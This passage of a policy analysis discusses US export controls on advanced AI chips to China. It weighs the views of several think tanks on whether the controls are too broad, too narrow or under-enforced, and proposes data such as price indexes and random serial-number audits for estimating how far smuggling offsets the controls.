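The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and the House of Representatives had not yet voted on, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports (Mangalorean, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). This could be a good way to raise the risk for every smuggler, because diversion needs freight agents, warehouse staff and bankers, and a reward would give each of them a reason to report it. The value of the reward depends on BIS collecting the fines, which is difficult when the culprit is a shell company in Malaysia.

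### Too broad, too narrow or poorly enforced

People who disagree about chip controls often focus on different quantities. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours policies to help innovative industries, has argued that broad controls deprive American chip companies of revenue they would spend on research, and encourage China to build up its own suppliers. Huawei's lead over Nvidia in lawful sales is consistent with the claim about Chinese suppliers. The claim about lost revenue is weaker while Nvidia can sell its chips elsewhere.

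An offset rate near 100 per cent would greatly strengthen ITIF's case, because American companies would be giving up sales for almost no gain in security. Even if the rate were low, ITIF could still be right if the controls made Huawei a strong competitor several years sooner. Testing that would require evidence about Chinese industry rather than counts of smuggled servers.

Grunewald and Fist, who wrote the CNAS study of smuggling, think the controls are sound but under-enforced. BIS's small budget and the long delays before indictments support this view, but it depends on enforcement reducing the number of chips smuggled as well as raising their price. The rise in B300 prices after the 2026 crackdown doesn't establish that fewer chips got through, since strong demand would also have raised prices. If doubling inspections cut smuggling by a quarter, their case would be very strong. If it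 cut smuggling by only 5 per cent, that would suggest the government should look to cheaper, automatic checks, several of which Grunewald recommends.

BIS's reasoning for the November 2026 rule on remote access implies that the earlier controls were too narrow. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". This reasoning is hard to fault, because a model trained in Johor is as useful in Beijing as one trained in China. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States.

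The most important estimate for judging the rule is the share of lost rentals that other channels replace after February 2027. If former tenants replace most of their lost computing power through smuggling or hidden leases, the rule will have achieved little while depriving Asian data centres of customers. If they buy Huawei chips instead, circumvention will have fallen, but Nvidia's warning will seem more justified.

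Chatham House takes the more sceptical view that chip controls matter less than their supporters think. In the decision rule, this is a claim about b, the value of denying a unit, so even a perfect estimate of circumvention couldn't settle it. An offset rate of zero would show that the controls had kept chips out of China, but not that the missing chips had made much difference. Testing the claim would require measuring how much worse a laboratory's models become with, say, half as much computing power.

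Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that the chips matter to them. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwells. Buyers who pay five times the normal price also expect a large benefit. But high commercial value doesn't show that the chips endanger American security, since a company may want the servers to run a shopping assistant.

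Several of these positions can be right at once. The ban on the H20 may have been too broad for what it achieved and the rules on rental too narrow, and BIS may have been too poorly staffed to enforce either.

### Data for a usable estimate

Estimating the circumvention elasticity requires regular data on prices and quantities, and an event that changes demand without changing smugglers' costs. Better price data would be the easiest of these to get. Each quarter, researchers could collect what buyers paid for a B300 server with a fixed specification in China and in the United States, and record whether the seller delivered it. They could find some transaction prices in loan documents, court files and resales of seized goods, and supplement these with asking prices. Liquid Compute already tracks rents, and a similar index inside China would show how scarcity there differs from scarcity elsewhere.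 Even so, two years of quarterly data would provide only eight observations, far too few for a precise estimate without further information.

**Random audits.** Every current estimate of quantity relies on a guess about how much smuggling investigators detect. An audit of randomly chosen serial numbers would largely replace that guess. Suppose auditors picked 2,000 servers at random from all those sold to buyers in Southeast Asia and found 10 per cent missing. The standard error would be:

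√(0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 8.7 to 11.3 per cent, whereas the upper bound of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled computing power is more than five times the lower bound. The true margin would be wider, because a diverter usually moves a whole order, so servers from the same buyer tend to go missing together. Auditors could reduce this problem by sampling many buyers and only a few machines from each. They would also need a complete register of serial numbers, which BIS does not have. The random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose could provide this estimate while also deterring smugglers, as long as BIS did not aim them all at suspicious customers.

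Licensing records show how many chips buyers wanted and how many they could get lawfully. These records are normally confidential, and the approvals of 2025–26 became public only because Brian Mast released them under his authority as committee chairman. A law of August 2025 requires BIS to report to Congress each year on certain licence applications and end-use checks. According to Steptoe's *Trump Signs Bipartisan Export Control Transparency Law* (2025), the reports cover only companies in arms-embargoed countries that are on the Entity List or a list of military end users, and everything except the overall statistics is exempt from publication. Researchers would need the quantities requested, approved and delivered for every buyer, perhaps with the names removed.

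With such records, they could compare companies that BIS treated differently. BIS approved all the chips Tencent asked for and about 8 per cent of those Alibaba asked for. If the chips had arrived, a later increase in Alibaba's use of rented or smuggled computing relative to Tencent's would have given some idea of the offset rate. But neither company received enough chips for the comparison to work.

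The effect of a control is easier to estimate if it starts at different times in different places. If BIS had required licences for Malaysia in November and Thailand in May, for example, researchers could have compared shipments through the two countries in the months between. BIS applied the requirement to all five countries at once, for the good reason that smugglers would have used whichever ones it left until later. Inspections are easier to stagger, because BIS can't visit every data centre in the same month. It could choose the order by lot and compare diversion at the sites it has visited with diversion at those still waiting. This would add little cost, although owners who knew they were on the list might behave better before anyone arrived.

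The most useful event for estimating η may be a decision by the Chinese government to release the H200s in Hong Kong, which should reduce demand for smuggled servers without any change in American enforcement. The effect could be large, because the reported 600,000 chips are close to Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If the price gap then fell by half, a fall of half in smuggling would suggest an elasticity of about 1, and a fall of three-quarters would suggest an elasticity of about 2. Researchers would need to start collecting prices and auditing serial numbers before the release, because they could not reconstruct the baseline afterwards. They would need to prepare in the same way for the 17 February 2027 deadline for existing Chinese tenants, which is less than eleven weeks away.
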